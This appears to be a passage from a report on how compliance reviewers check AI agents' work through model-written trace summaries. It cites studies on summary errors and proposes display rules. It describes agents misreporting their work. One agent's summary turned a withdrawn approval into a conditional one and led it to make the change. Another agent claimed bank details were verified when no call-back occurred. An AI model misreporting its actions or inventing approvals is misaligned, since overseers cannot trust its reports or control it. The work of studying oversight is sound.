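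Software can detect that something is missing if it has a list of what should be there. AgentGUI includes an automatic manager that divides a task into criteria, then looks for evidence of each in the trace and the agent's files. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a task that specified all 15 required files, which made a missing one easy to detect. After one audit, the completion rate of one small model rose from 44% to 78%. A company can do the same for its controls by listing the checks that each kind of action requires.

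### Errors in summaries written by models

A model can make mistakes when it summarises a trace. One researcher used Atlas for about a week and saw a chat summary that suggested an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to obtain the intended dataset. This is only one case, but it shows why reviewers need to be able to go from a summary back to the steps it describes.

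Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger check in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, a search for ordinary requests that lead agents to do damage. One model summarized each run step by step from its screenshots, and another used the summary to judge whether the agent had done something harmful. Three people with access to the full traces then examined 166 of the flagged runs.

A majority of annotators judged 34 of the 166 flags (20.5%) to be wrong. In 11 of those cases, about 7% of all flagged runs, at least one annotator concluded that the harmful action hadn't happened. The other errors mostly concerned interpretation, such as whether the action was harmful. Flags for more serious harms were more reliable. Five of the 44 flags in the two highest categories were wrong, compared with 13 of 42 in the two lowest.

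The paper's 79.5% "true positive rate" is the precision of the flags, meaning the share that were correct, not the share of harmful runs the software caught. The annotators also examined 50 runs that the software had passed and agreed with 49 of those verdicts. This is encouraging, but the number of harmful runs the software would miss elsewhere depends on how common they are. The researchers designed the requests to provoke harm, so precision would probably be lower in a company where faults are rare.

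Summaries can also contain approvals that nobody gave. When an agent works for a long time, the software may replace most of its history with a handoff summary that the agent wrote, and the agent then continues from that summary. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested how accurately such summaries described what the agent was allowed to do by checking them against a separate list of permissions for each task.

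In one run, Ben Mehta approved a name change and withdrew his approval two steps later. The agent wrote in its summary that he had approved the change subject to a condition. Chu restarted the agent from this summary four times, and it made the change twice. The agent never made the change when the false sentence was replaced with neutral text.

| False statement in the summary | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
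|---|---|---|
| An action had approval when it didn't | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| An action needed approval or was forbidden when it wasn't | 1.2% | 2.4% |

These rates are probably underestimates. Software selected suspicious summaries for two AI readers to confirm or reject, so nobody looked for false statements in the summaries it didn't select. When Chu checked a sample without AI help, he accepted most of the cases that the AI readers had confirmed, plus 12 that they hadn't. But the rates may not apply to a company's own agents, because both models are small and every task included a tempting action that the rules didn't allow.

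Even a low rate of false approvals matters when faults are rare. If 10,000 runs each had one such summary, a 1.3% rate would produce 130 summaries containing a false approval, compared with 20 faulty runs in the invented month. Not every false approval leads to a wrong action, but an officer who relied on these summaries would think permission had been given when it had not. About half of the false approvals that Chu traced followed a remark by someone with no authority to approve, such as a comment that certain changes "don't need approval". The email in Norvale's name could also lead to a false approval in a summary.

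Chu replaced the vague instruction "Some actions need approval" with a sentence explaining where approval requirements come from. On new tasks, this cut the share of summaries with invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3%. Agents sought approval about as often as before when they needed it.

Chu measured false additions, not omissions. He cites other work showing that agents take prohibited actions when their summary has lost a safety rule. That work studied summaries read by agents, so it doesn't show how often a summary written for a person leaves out the sign of a fault (the quantity *s*). A company can measure *s* by planting faults in traces, generating the summaries, and having someone who knows about the faults check the summaries for signs of them.

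### Rules for a reviewer's summary

These studies support some practical rules, but most of the rules have not been tested directly with reviewers. The table gives the reason for each rule and how strong its support is.

| Rule | Reason | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Show irreversible actions word for word, with amounts and account numbers | Merged steps hide details, and one participant believed a log that misreported the cart | Proposed |
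| List the agent's assumptions | The checklist with assumptions had the best results of the three hand-made summaries | Tested together with other features; the final display caught no more errors |
| List required checks, including those with no evidence | Participants wanted to see what the agent hadn't found, and a trace has no step for a missing check | Proposed |
| Link every claim to the original step | Participants worked faster with linked evidence in both the Microsoft Research and HANSEL studies | Tested for speed; no clear gain in errors caught |
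| Never show a tick without independent evidence | Confidence in missed errors rose when ticks followed the agent's account | Proposed; no comparison with and without ticks |
| Separate the system's record from the agent's statements | The agent's summaries sometimes contained approvals that nobody had given | Proposed |

The rule about ticks needs a definition of independent evidence. A tick beside "call-back made" should mean that the phone system recorded an outgoing call to the number on file before the account changed. That record would prove only that someone phoned, not that the supplier confirmed the new account, so the display should show the time, number and length of the call instead of a tick.

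A display should also show "unknown" differently from "not done". If the phone log was unavailable, the officer needs to find out whether someone called, but if the log is complete and shows no call, the officer can stop the payment immediately. The final Microsoft Research display distinguished unknown requirements from contradicted ones, but it based its marks on the agent's account.

A model can still write the summary if it has to follow such rules. *GenMem* (2026) includes instructions for summarising runs so that other agents can learn from them. The model must write numbered steps instead of a one-line abstract, invent no evidence, and mark a run as low in evidence if it contains only a final answer. The same instructions would also suit a summary for a compliance officer. For payments and changes to bank details, having ordinary software copy the tool calls into the summary would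 be safer than having a model restate them.

The order of the display may matter too. An officer could see the missing checks first, then the actions, then the agent's explanation. Before showing the summary, the company could also ask the officer to write down which checks the run required, much as the experiments made people think before they saw an AI's answer. A form based on the security analysts' four-stage procedure could serve the same purpose.

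### The Norvale summary rewritten

Under these rules, the summary of the accounts-payable run could look like this:

| Item | What the officer sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Required check | Call-back to the number on file before changing bank details: no call in the phone log | Company rules; phone system |
| Irreversible action | Paid €48,200 to the account on file for invoice 2291; bank replied "accepted" | Step 8 |
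| Change to bank details | Replaced Norvale Packaging's account number; old and new numbers shown in full | Step 6 |
| Origin of the change | Email in Norvale's name; no independent confirmation of the sender | Step 2 |
| Assumption | The agent treated "bank verified: yes" as covering the new account; the field was last set before the email arrived | Steps 4 and 5; supplier database |
| Agent's statement, not confirmed | "New bank details verified" | Step 10 |
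| Other steps | Invoice matched to purchase order; confirmation sent to the sender of the email | Steps 7 and 9 |

The officer can read this in about a minute, and each source would link to the original record. The first row is enough to reject the run. The assumption row covers the misleading database field. If the agent had also written a false call note, it would appear among the agent's unconfirmed statements, and the phone log would still show no call.

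To produce this summary, the compliance officer has to list the checks each kind of action requires, and the system's administrator has to explain what the database fields mean. The software also needs access to the phone log and the supplier database, because the trace doesn't show the missing call or the date of the old bank check. A company can do this much more easily for a few high-risk actions than for everything an agent might do.

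The rewritten summary could still miss other faults. If the agent had paid the same invoice twice in separate runs, none of these rows would show it, and a tidy table might make the officer less likely to look for it. A company should test the summary before relying on it. Half of its officers could review runs with the one-line version and half with the table, with the full trace available to both. The runs should contain planted faults, including some that the table covers and some that it doesn't. If officers with the table catch more skipped call-backs but fewer duplicate payments, the table has narrowed their attention.
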